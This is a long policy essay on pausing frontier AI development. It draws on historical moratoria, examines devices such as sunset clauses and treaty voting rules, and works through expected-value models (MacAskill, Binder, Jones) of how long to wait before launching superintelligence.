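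New York's pause on large-scale fracking had an end condition that was easy to meet, since officials only had to finish reviewing its effects. The state withheld permits from 2008 while the review was under way. Officials finished it, cited unresolved questions about health and announced a ban in December 2014, which the legislature wrote into law in 2020. This kind of end condition guarantees that officials will decide, but they may decide not to let the work resume.

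### What seems to predict an ending

The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses ended after scientists or officials met conditions within their control. Biologists designed safer laboratories, and the federal government wrote a review policy. California's pause on new nuclear plants depends on a national waste repository that developers can't build themselves, and the pause on editing embryos depends on broad public agreement, though nobody can say exactly how broad is enough.

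The number of parties that must agree to end a pause also matters. Any one of three governments could end the nuclear moratorium, while changing the whaling moratorium takes a three-quarters majority in the whaling commission. Its members accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches in the 1990s but never agreed on a full scheme for using it. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Norway had already resumed under a formal objection to the moratorium.

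Commercial pressure does not reliably predict whether a pause will end. Gas companies badly wanted to drill in New York but failed to get the pause there lifted, perhaps partly because they could drill in Pennsylvania instead. The biologists who paused experiments in 1974 had little commercial backing, yet they soon resumed them. New technology can also change the case for a restriction. In June 2025, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight within 180 days and replace it with a standard based on noise. A few months earlier, a start-up had said it had flown faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground.

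Eight cases are too few to separate these features. Three ended within about three years, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often pauses end quickly. People remember restrictions that caused a long fight or a dramatic reversal and tend to forget those that lapsed quietly. Writers also choose examples to illustrate both outcomes, so the even split in Barnett's list, with three pauses that ended and three that hardened, is not evidence of how often pauses harden.

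Larger collections have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others, so it leaves out restrictions that failed. A reader of Heninger's essay complained that the essay also omitted failed bans, which tend to involve things people can make secretly with few resources. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many need much more analysis. The list includes weapons that nobody built and projects that governments cancelled, which aren't temporary pauses.

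People also underestimate restraint, Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), because technologies that nobody built leave few traces and historians may assume they would never have worked. But later writers may also mistake ordinary failures for restraint. Maas lists electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries surely mattered too.

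Modern cases cannot show that a pause is permanent, because the oldest pauses still in effect have lasted only about half a century. Heninger likewise considers his evidence useful for judging a 100-year pause but not a 1,000-year one. Even the 250-year restriction on firearms in Japan that Maas mentions eventually ended.

### Profits, rivals and global enforcement

Large benefits don't guarantee that a pause will end. AI Impacts estimates that 100,000 to a million people died during the COVID pandemic for lack of challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and that some countries forgo billions of dollars a year by resisting nuclear power. But companies couldn't have collected much of this benefit, because it would have gone to the public. AI Impacts expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, which would give them a stronger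 reason to fight a ban.

Several other conditions that helped stop past technologies are weak or absent in AI. In his 2022 essay, Maas lists long projects with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI companies sell each new model, and several compete at the frontier. Of these conditions, only public aversion may now be growing. A government that expects a rival to end a pause also has a reason to end it first, as in 1961.

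A pause by one company or one country would probably end when others caught up. But ordinary regulation might hold AI back for longer than one would expect from rivalry alone. Heninger observes that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities and doesn't simply move abroad when regulators crush it there. He also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would go elsewhere. He thinks a 50-year pause wouldn't require a police state, and that life would keep improving in other ways, much as it did after nuclear construction stalled.

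Barnett disagrees about longer pauses. He argues that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because each country gains so much from being one, and that a country could gain far more by breaking an AI pause. As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch individual researchers as well as data centres. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He worries that the distrust and corruption created by such a state would outlast the pause, as political differences between East and West Germany have outlasted their division.

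One critic replied that governments would almost certainly rather end the pause than build such a state. This is a good reason to think most pauses would collapse before becoming permanent, but it doesn't apply if the enforcement system already exists. Every restriction in the table left somebody a way out. Japan could leave the whaling commission without fearing an attack on its ships, and American researchers could look for private money after losing federal funds. A country that left the draft treaty to build superintelligence would risk attack, so these cases probably understate the risk that a global ban would become permanent.

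Another of Heninger's readers thinks that cheap drones and AI surveillance will soon let governments enforce many more bans, even against determined resistance. If so, halting frontier AI while letting governments use existing models for surveillance could make the halt much harder to end. In response to the worry about very long-lasting police states, Heninger argues that even a powerful institution won't last 1,000 years unless at least its elite believe in it. But people could come to believe in an AI ban too. Barnett fears that after centuries of stability, they would see technological stasis as natural and desirable.

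### Making a pause end

A sunset clause ends a pause on a fixed date unless lawmakers pass a new law, so officials who want to postpone the decision have to act. That would help against both of Bostrom's forms of repeated postponement, but it wouldn't stop lawmakers who were determined to extend the pause. In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months and allowed a few more tests between then and a later cut-off. President Clinton extended the suspension before any of them took place, and more than 30 years later the United States still hadn't exploded another nuclear device.

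A sunset clause also ends a pause on a set date, whether or not AI has become safe. If a five-year pause ended while researchers still couldn't tell whether a model was hiding its goals, development would restart at a dangerous time. Companies would also know the date in advance and could prepare huge training runs for that day, unless lawmakers limited the size of the first runs after the pause.

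Regular renewal votes let lawmakers respond to what researchers have learned, but they can become routine. Since 2015 Congress has used a clause in yearly spending bills to stop the FDA from considering applications for heritable genome editing. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, and the full committee soon put it back. Legislators seldom reject a whole spending bill because of one clause. A separate vote on an AI pause would attract more attention, especially if continuing the pause required a larger majority each time.

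The voting rule matters even more in a treaty. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could prolong the pause alone. Requiring both to vote to continue it would greatly reduce the risk of a permanent pause, but would also let the less cautious government end the pause by refusing. An arms treaty with an expiry date can also lapse while countries still need it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

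Of these devices, only testable end conditions tie the length of a pause to safety, but they are hard to write. Proof that superintelligence is safe would be impossible to provide, while a requirement to publish a safety plan would be too easy to meet. A better condition might be that independent evaluators can predict, from tests on a smaller model, how a larger one will behave in situations that appear unmonitored. Researchers would have to be free to train models large enough for the test. Otherwise the pause would block the research needed to end it, the same trap that opposition to geoengineering experiments creates.

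The best arrangement would probably combine these measures. A government might set a five-year limit, end the pause earlier if AI systems passed agreed tests, and extend it only by a separate vote. To correct for how people blame regulators, it could require the agency to publish estimates of both the danger and the lives lost by waiting. None of this would bind a future legislature, but people who wanted a permanent ban would have to say so and win a vote.

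### Can people undo a pause that lasts too long?

Supporters of a halt have a strong reply to the worry that a pause would become permanent. Later generations can end a pause that goes on too long, but they can't undo an AI takeover. The ban on supersonic flight shows that a government can reconsider a rule after half a century. Restarting AI development might also be easier than reviving the American nuclear industry. Developers could start again from saved models and published research, whereas the nuclear industry built so few plants that it lost the chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

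This reply requires only that people keep a real chance of ending the pause. At a 2 per cent chance each year, the pause would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but only about one chance in 600 million of lasting 1,000. A pause can therefore be very long without being permanent. It becomes permanent if the yearly chance of ending it falls towards zero, or if humanity dies out first.

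Suppose people have a chance *h* of ending the pause each year, and *e* is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity while it lasts. If both stay constant, the chance that the pause never ends is about:

e/(h + e)

If *e* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent when *h* is 10 per cent, 5 per cent when *h* is 2 per cent, and 50 per cent when *h* is also 0.1 per cent. The pause wouldn't be to blame for all of those catastrophes, because some might have happened with advanced AI too. But the figures show why being able to reverse a pause isn't enough if governments hardly ever do it. A global regime that suppressed its critics could bring *h* close to zero, which would make the reply much weaker.

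The reply is also much stronger on an impersonal view, where even a century's delay hardly matters. But someone who is 40 today would be 90 after a 50-year pause. Many people now alive would have died by then, and they wouldn't benefit from their grandchildren being free to restart AI development.

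## Would a slower transition make surviving futures better?

Humanity could avoid both extinction and AI takeover and still have a poor future. It might live under a permanent dictatorship, depend on industries run by digital minds that suffer, or settle into a pleasant society that achieves very little of what was possible. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects the assumption that futures divide sharply into very good ones and catastrophes. If many surviving futures lie in between, a pause's effect on their quality could matter as much as its effect on survival.

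### Survival multiplied by quality

The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, splits the expected value of the long-term future into two factors:

V = S × F

S (Surviving) is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) counts a loss as near-total if it leaves value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Extinction normally meets that test, and so does a takeover by AI with worthless goals. A lasting dictatorship might instead count as a poor surviving future.

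On MacAskill's figures of 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for quality, raising quality to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as eliminating every risk to survival. He puts quality so low because he thinks a society like ours without its obvious flaws, which most people would call utopia, might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. Someone who thinks such a society would be nearly as good as possible should put quality much higher, which makes survival relatively more important. A percentage point of quality is worth eight points of survival at 80 and 10 per cent, but only 1.3 points at 65 and 50 per cent.

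A pause could change both factors. Suppose it would raise the chance of survival from 80 to 85 per cent.

| Case | Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Expected value (best future = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 10% | 8.0 |
| Pause, with no effect on quality | 85% | 10% | 8.5 |
| Pause, and people use the time well | 85% | 12% | 10.2 |
| Pause, and politics gets worse | 85% | 9% | 7.7 |

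A fall in quality from 10 to about 9.4 per cent would cancel the gain in survival. Nobody can estimate the quality of the long-term future that precisely. Under the extinction definition this doesn't matter, because the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe in all three cases.

The gain in survival may also be worth less than it looks, because a world that narrowly avoids catastrophe is probably badly run. In MacAskill's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a quality of 1 per cent. If we learned that a catastrophe would have happened without some intervention, we should be 95 per cent confident that our world was badly run, and its expected quality would drop from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent. But a pause would also be some evidence that the world was well run, since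 governments able to agree on one are probably better than most at cooperating.

MacAskill says the strongest objection to his argument is that nobody knows how to raise F, and he guesses that such work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. A company can do alignment research by itself, but rules on AI rights or the use of space may need many governments to agree. MacAskill replies that research on AI takeover looked similarly hopeless a decade ago, and that years of early work made it practical. That reply depends on having enough time for similar early work on quality. He accepts that such work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, and a pause could provide that time.

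*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* questions whether anyone can predict the effects of such work. For instance, a space treaty written now might be worse than one written later with a superintelligence's help. Forethought thinks the general argument for leaving problems until later is overstated, and some opportunities do close early. The critic also points out that F could be negative, in which case raising the chance of survival would do harm. This could happen if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreated digital minds on a vast scale.

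### What people could do with the time

The clearest use of extra time is to prevent coups. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to obey. If AI systems replaced enough of them, the leader would only need to control the systems. Legislatures could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, divide the authority to instruct it among several people, and let outsiders check it for secret loyalties. Those rules would have to be in force before governments automated their armies.

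Rules for sharing wealth and power have a similar deadline, because workers can bargain now: they can strike, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, most income would go to the owners of chips and models, and everyone else would have little to bargain with. People will also eventually have to decide who may use the resources of space. MacAskill thinks that decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for dividing up other star systems, and that sensible proposals would meet little resistance while so few people are paying attention.

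If digital minds can suffer and companies run billions of copies, their treatment could matter more than anything that happens to humans. Researchers could use a pause to study which systems might have welfare before industries depend on them. But MacAskill warns that people may deny AIs welfare rights out of self-interest, and a pause wouldn't remove that motive.

Moral reflection becomes urgent when a decision would lock in values, because a moral mistake in a superintelligence's fixed goals could last as long as the system. A delay would also give people a chance to vote. A two-year delay would always include an election for the US House of Representatives, and a five-year delay would include a national election in most democracies. Even if voters didn't improve the outcome, their consent would partly answer Häggström's complaint that developers are exposing people to a risk they never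 accepted.

### Could superintelligence solve the remaining problems?

In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Michael Dickens discusses problems that would remain even if researchers could align superintelligence, including misuse, permanent mass unemployment and conflicts that cause enormous suffering. He argues that a global halt would help with all of them at once. He thinks solving them one by one is less promising, because the future could be catastrophically bad if even one went unsolved.

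Dickens thinks the obvious alternative, aligning a superintelligence first and letting it solve the rest, would fail whether or not people could change its goals later. If they couldn't, they would have to get its values right beforehand. If they could, the first person to control it might take over the world, and wide access would let bad actors misuse it. He accepts that some design might avoid both dangers but thinks it is very far off.

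A commenter replied that the remaining problem is a political struggle rather than a deep philosophical puzzle, because a fully aligned superintelligence would do what its owner would want after careful thought, including about animals and digital minds. The outcome would then depend on whose values it serves. Dickens answered that there is "basically zero chance" that good people would win such a struggle. He gives little evidence for this extreme claim, and constitutions have restrained many ambitious leaders. If the commenter is right, a pause helps only if people use it to change who will control superintelligence.

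The number of problems also affects how long a pause should be. If the benefit of time grew with its logarithm, extending a pause from six months to a year would help as much as extending it from 10 years to 20, which favours short pauses. Suppose instead that people have a 50 per cent chance of solving each of four independent problems in time, and that every decade of pause halves the chance of failing at each one. Their chance of solving all four is then 6 per cent with no pause, 32 per cent after one decade, 59 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. The second decade adds slightly more than the first. With only one problem, the second decade would add half as much as the first.

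### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a much longer wait, which they call the long reflection. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker) quotes the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value" before it decides on anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects suggested lengths, including centuries or more (Ord), perhaps a million years (MacAskill) and thousands or millions of years (the writer Wei Dai). By Ord's figures, waiting even a million years would put hardly any galaxies out of reach.

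A pause on AI would begin while existential risk was still high, whereas the long reflection would begin after humanity had reduced that risk to an acceptable level. Someone can therefore support either without the other.

Hanson calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". One reason to agree is that somebody would have to spend centuries stopping every group on Earth from leaving for the stars, and might never give up that power. One participant in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the disagreement to values, because Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards.

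In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) worries that people would reflect badly. War and commerce reward groups that understand the world, and without that pressure people might become worse at finding the truth. Larks gives the example of Japan, which, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance during its long isolation. But Japan shut out foreign ideas, which makes it a poor model for a worldwide debate, and knowing how to win wars or customers is different from knowing what is good. The objection has some force against a pause of many decades but hardly any against a five-year pause.

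MacAskill now proposes a goal that doesn't depend on everyone stopping. He calls it viatopia, a state of society from which people could reach a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

### How a pause could make the future worse

Nora Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that enforcing a worldwide pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. Counting chips in large data centres intrudes on very few people, but if training became cheaper, inspectors would have to watch private individuals too. An authority with those powers could use them against its political opponents. If it also controlled the only approved AI models, those opponents might never be able to remove it.

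An AI race could also end in tyranny, so the risk of tyranny with a pause needs to be compared with the risk without one. Suppose that without a pause humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and that a surviving future has a 10 per cent chance of being a permanent tyranny with almost no value. If a pause raised the chance of survival to 85 per cent and left free futures equally good, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of tyranny in a surviving future stayed below about 15 per cent.

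In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi accepts that slowing AI means letting some group of people choose part of the world's path, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He concludes that people should work out the best way to do it. That answer is reasonable for a national limit on the pace of AI development, which courts and voters can overturn, but less reassuring for a treaty that a country can't leave without risking attack.

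A ban could also push AI work into secret military programmes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then expanded a hidden programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Coups would be harder to prevent in a secret AI programme, because commanders would want obedient systems and few outsiders could check those systems. The 1972 treaty had no inspections, so the example is stronger evidence against an unverified ban than against one with inspectors in data centres.

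When an economy stagnates, one group can become richer only if another becomes poorer. This can make politics more zero-sum, and voters may have less patience with the claims of foreigners, future people or digital minds. But pausing frontier training for a few years would forgo some growth without causing stagnation, because existing AI and the rest of the economy would still be in place. A pause of several decades might cause stagnation.

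Different leaders may also be in charge when development resumes. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a pause that began in early 2027 and lasted more than two years would end under his successor. Xi Jinping has no term limit. Nobody knows who will govern either country in ten years, but this uncertainty counts against a pause only if today's leaders are better than their likely successors.

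### Do societies use extra time well?

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause. By early December 2026, governments had had more than three and a half years to act, but the American state laws and voluntary accord of that period set no limit on how fast AI could improve and did little to prevent AI-assisted coups, share wealth or protect digital minds.

This is weak evidence about a pause, because development continued throughout. Officials might achieve more if they weren't trying to keep up with new models, or less, since new models and accidents are what made many of them pay attention. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful. He may be right, but no such pause happened, so we can't check.

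Other cases are mixed. The biologists who paused some DNA experiments in 1974 agreed on precautions within a year. Factory farming is a discouraging example. In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens says that nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong, yet it persists. He concedes that people mostly don't care about AI welfare either, and that an aligned superintelligence might handle such problems better than humans would. A commenter adds that many companies and governments could afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, but none has.

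Institutions may use extra time best when a problem is narrow and threatens the people in charge. Legislators have an obvious interest in preventing coups, but less incentive to protect digital minds, which can't vote. A few chosen examples can't establish this pattern, though, and none of them involves pausing a technology as profitable as AI.

### Before or after human-level AI

If governments slow AI only after it reaches human level, it might help institutions prepare, which it can't do much before then. Davidson tentatively suggests that a pause could do ten times as much good once AI can help significantly with this work. He would therefore choose an international pause starting in two years over one starting now. He expects AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophy requires only thought.

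Dickens is more doubtful. Developers can easily train AI on tasks where they can check the answers, but even experts may be unable to say whether Kant was a better philosopher than Hume. So AI could become good at AI research well before it becomes good at philosophy, and superintelligence might arrive before people have useful advice. AI might also give advice that is persuasive but mistaken, which could be worse than no advice.

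Waiting could also make a pause harder to achieve, according to *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, because human-level AI would be extremely profitable and could let someone in a garage do research that once needed a team of PhDs. The essay acknowledges that public opposition to AI over job losses might be strong enough to outweigh these obstacles.

A late halt might not help institutions much either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, even if companies stop adding computing power. New weapons, surveillance tools and disputes over resources could keep emerging after frontier training stopped.

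The best time to slow down therefore depends on the problem.

| Problem | Slowing before human-level AI | Slowing after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted coups | Legislatures can act before governments automate their forces | Whoever controls the best systems may be too strong to restrain |
| Sharing wealth | Workers can still bargain, but nobody knows how large the gains will be | The gains are clearer, but workers have less power |
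| Digital minds | Fewer businesses depend on them | Researchers can study more advanced systems |
| Moral reflection | People think slowly and mostly unaided | AI can help if it is good at philosophy and people can check its work |
| Public consent | Voters have to judge something they haven't seen | Voters have experience of it, but AI may influence their views |

The strongest reason to start a slowdown early is to prevent coups, though some of the slowdown may be worth saving for later, most of all for work on moral philosophy. The early period may be ending, since METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development.

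Governments could also slow down at both stages. Davidson agrees that a pause now might make a later one more likely, but fears it could make one less likely if people thought the first had achieved nothing. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a deal between the United States and China that would replace an explosion in AI capability with steadier yearly progress.

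As a smaller step, the United States could commit now to a one-month halt when AI passes an agreed threshold, and to holding an international convention on weapons, space and digital minds during that month. A month is far too short to write good treaties from scratch, but negotiators could prepare drafts in the years before.

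## One calculation under several definitions

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of when to launch superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but humanity might die out from another cause in the meantime. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of background risk. With a small change, the model can include the other losses a pause might cause and show how the best length of a pause depends on what counts as a catastrophe.

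### The rule for when to launch

Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of ending in a misaligned takeover, and research cuts this risk, *P*, by 10 per cent a year. After *t* years *P* is 0.2e^(−rt), where *r* is about 0.105. Each year of waiting also loses a fraction *h* of the future's expected value. For example, if a pause that never ended would forfeit the whole future, a 1 per cent yearly chance of that makes *h* 0.01. The share of the future's value that people can expect to keep is then:

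V(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

The first factor is the share left after waiting, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds.

The best time to launch comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. Research removes risk at a rate of *rP*, while delay loses value at a rate of *h*(1 − *P*). With *P* at 20 per cent and *h* at 0.01, another year removes about two percentage points of risk and costs about 0.8 points of value, so waiting is better. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it. The gain and the loss are equal when:

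rP = h(1 − P), so P = h/(h + r)

The best time to launch is when the risk falls to this level, which takes (1/r) ln[0.2(h + r)/h] years. If *h* is above about 2.6 per cent a year, the best time is immediately. Setting *h* to the yearly death rate of people now alive gives nearly the same threshold as Bostrom's life-expectancy formula.

### The best wait under each definition

The results in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the starting risk or the rate at which research reduces it. In the rows that define catastrophe as lost potential, a permanent pause counts as a total loss of that potential.

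| What counts as a loss | Yearly loss, *h* | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only, with no other cause of extinction | 0 | No level | Never launch |
| Extinction only, with a natural risk of 1 in 1,000 per century | 0.001% | 0.01% | 73 years |
| Lost potential, if only cosmic delay matters | One in a billion | About one in 100 million | 160 years |
| Lost potential, with a yearly permanence risk of 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
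| Lost potential, with a yearly permanence risk of 1% | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| The same, if waiting improves surviving futures by 0.5% a year | 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years |
| Permanence risk of 1%, if a misaligned future keeps half the value | 1% | 17% | 16 months |

In the first row, waiting loses nothing, so waiting another year is always better than launching. The second row uses Ord's upper limit on natural extinction risk and assumes that superintelligence would remove that risk. The one-in-a-billion figure in the third row comes from Bostrom's assumption of a billion-year future. Using Ord's estimate of one in five billion instead would add about 15 years to the wait.

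The yearly loss affects the result more than any other input. Raising the permanence risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year cuts the best wait from 29 years to eight, and the definition of catastrophe determines whether that risk is counted. With a permanence risk of 1 per cent a year, raising the starting risk from 20 to 50 per cent lengthens the best wait from eight years to about 17. If the starting risk stays at 20 per cent but research cuts it by 5 per cent a year instead of 10, the best wait falls to four years, because waiting achieves less. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once.

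The definitions can also lead to the same waiting time. Binder's example assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Someone who cares only about extinction and accepts that figure should wait 29 years, as should someone who cares about lost potential and puts the permanence risk at 0.1 per cent.

The value of a misaligned future has the largest proportional effect on the wait when permanence risk is high. If such a future keeps half the value, a takeover loses only half as much, so the acceptable risk doubles. The wait then falls from eight years to 16 months at a permanence risk of 1 per cent, and from 29 years to 22 at 0.1 per cent.

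If waiting improves surviving futures by a fraction *q* a year, *h* − *q* replaces *h* in the rule. If *q* is at least *h*, the rule implies never launching, but this can't hold for long, because a surviving future can't become better than the best one possible. If deteriorating politics made surviving futures 1 per cent worse each year, a permanence risk of 1 per cent would justify waiting only about two years.

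The model also assumes that the risk of a pause becoming permanent grows with each year it lasts. If adopting a pause instead carried a single 5 per cent chance that it would never end, whatever its intended length, that chance would affect whether to pause but not for how long. Only cosmic delay would then count against a longer pause, and a 160-year pause would keep 95 per cent of the future's expected value, compared with 80 per cent for an immediate launch.

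### The cost of a wrong estimate

Nobody knows the permanence risk, so people might choose how long to wait based on the wrong figure. The table shows the share of the future's expected value they would keep if they did.

| Wait before launch | Only cosmic delay matters | Permanence risk of 0.1% a year | Permanence risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 91% | 91% | 84% |
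| 29 years | 99% | 96% | 74% |
| 160 years | Almost 100% | 85% | 20% |

An eight-year wait is better than an immediate launch in every column. A 160-year wait keeps nearly all of the future's value if the pause is certain to end, but loses four-fifths of it if there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the pause becomes permanent.

If a misaligned future would keep half the value and the permanence risk is 1 per cent, the launch date makes little difference. Launching at once keeps 90.0 per cent of the value, waiting 16 months keeps 90.1 per cent and waiting eight years keeps 88 per cent.

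### Income, longer lives and acceptable risk

Binder's model gives success a fixed value. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for particular benefits. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

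How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The one-in-three limit that Matthew Barnett cites assumes that γ is 1. In that case, society should use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich. When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent risk. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start, even when γ is 1.

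Jones's second model offers one choice between launching AI now and never launching it. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
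| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk, because it can't raise welfare above a fixed maximum. Longer lives justify far more risk, since extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

Tom Houlden (2024), in an online extension of *The AI Dilemma*, explains why the figures for longer lives are near 25 per cent. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the longer life is worth about 67 undiscounted years and the shorter one 50. People could therefore accept a one-in-four chance of losing everything and be no worse off on average.

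Jones finds that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the risk people will accept. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because longer lives also make the population grow faster for ever.

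This doesn't contradict the astronomical waste argument, because a pause only postpones the longer lives, whereas a refusal in Jones's second model is permanent. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall further, and that his calculations would apply then. So a 20 per cent risk could be well below his limit and still be too high to justify launching today, if another year's research would lower it substantially.

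The acceptable risk also depends heavily on how value grows with population. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* considers AI that doubles population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. If doubling the population doubles the value, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent. It falls to 36 per cent if value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 per cent in a version that assumes more risk aversion.

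One of Houlden's two changes to Jones's first model lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. With γ close to 1, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk worth accepting falls from about 31 per cent to 14.

The other change allows a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9. With AI growth of 30 per cent a year, the pause changes the value of the future by between roughly −0.4 and +3.3 per cent. It helps only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either people discount the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Houlden points out that a discount rate can also stand for a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, so it works much like *h* in Binder's model.

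Houlden also calculated the best length of pause. He found that in many cases no pause was worthwhile, and in others the best length was, for example, five or 13 years. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some additional cases, so the original results are poor evidence against pausing.

Spending can make waiting more productive. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In the adapted Binder model with a permanence risk of 1 per cent, doubling the yearly cut in risk from 10 to 20 per cent would shorten the best wait from eight years to seven and lower the risk at launch from 8.7 to 4.3 per cent.

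### An estimate that favours waiting until 2100

The online essay *Pausing AI Is Positive Expected Value* compares getting superintelligence in 2034, with a 50 per cent chance of it going well, to getting it in 2100, with a 70 per cent chance. It values success at 10²⁶ dollars, about the yearly output of a trillion Earths, and puts the cost of the 66-year delay at 1 per cent of that, or 10²⁴ dollars. Failure loses at least a trillion future lives, which the essay values at a million dollars each, or 10¹⁸ dollars in total. The expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars for 2034 and 7 × 10²⁵ for 2100. The essay concludes that no reasonable choice of numbers would make pausing the wrong decision.

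A commenter objected to the essay's baseline, a future without superintelligence, which is given a value of zero. In that future, life keeps improving until 2100, so the calculation leaves out the chance that civilisation permanently collapses before then. The author replied that readers could change the baseline but that this probably wouldn't affect the conclusion.

The earlier launch has the higher expected value if there is more than about a 28 per cent chance that humanity never reaches a launch in 2100, which could happen because of collapse or a pause that never ends. Over 66 years, that is a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year. On the essay's figures, a permanent ban is almost as bad as a failed launch, because the trillion lives it preserves are worth only a hundred-millionth as much as success. A yearly risk of 0.5 per cent may be too high, but it isn't an unreasonable guess.

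The commenter also thought a future run by misaligned AI might have considerable value. If it had half the value of a good future, an 11 per cent chance of never reaching the launch would be enough to reverse the essay's conclusion. The essay also assumes slow progress on safety, with risk falling from 50 to 30 per cent over 66 years, or less than 0.8 per cent a year. Someone who expects faster progress could support a much shorter pause.

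### What the model omits

Binder's rule applies to a single decision-maker who can hold everyone else back. In a race, each year of waiting also brings some chance that a rival launches first, at whatever risk it is willing to take. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan explains this by modelling the race as a game in which each side tries to move first.

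Binder adds that self-interested actors will accept more risk than is good for humanity, because their own survival is less secure than humanity's. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk fell to 8.7 per cent. Humanity, facing a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, should wait until the risk fell to 0.9 per cent. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire if it persuaded that government to launch before a more patient developer had made the system safer.

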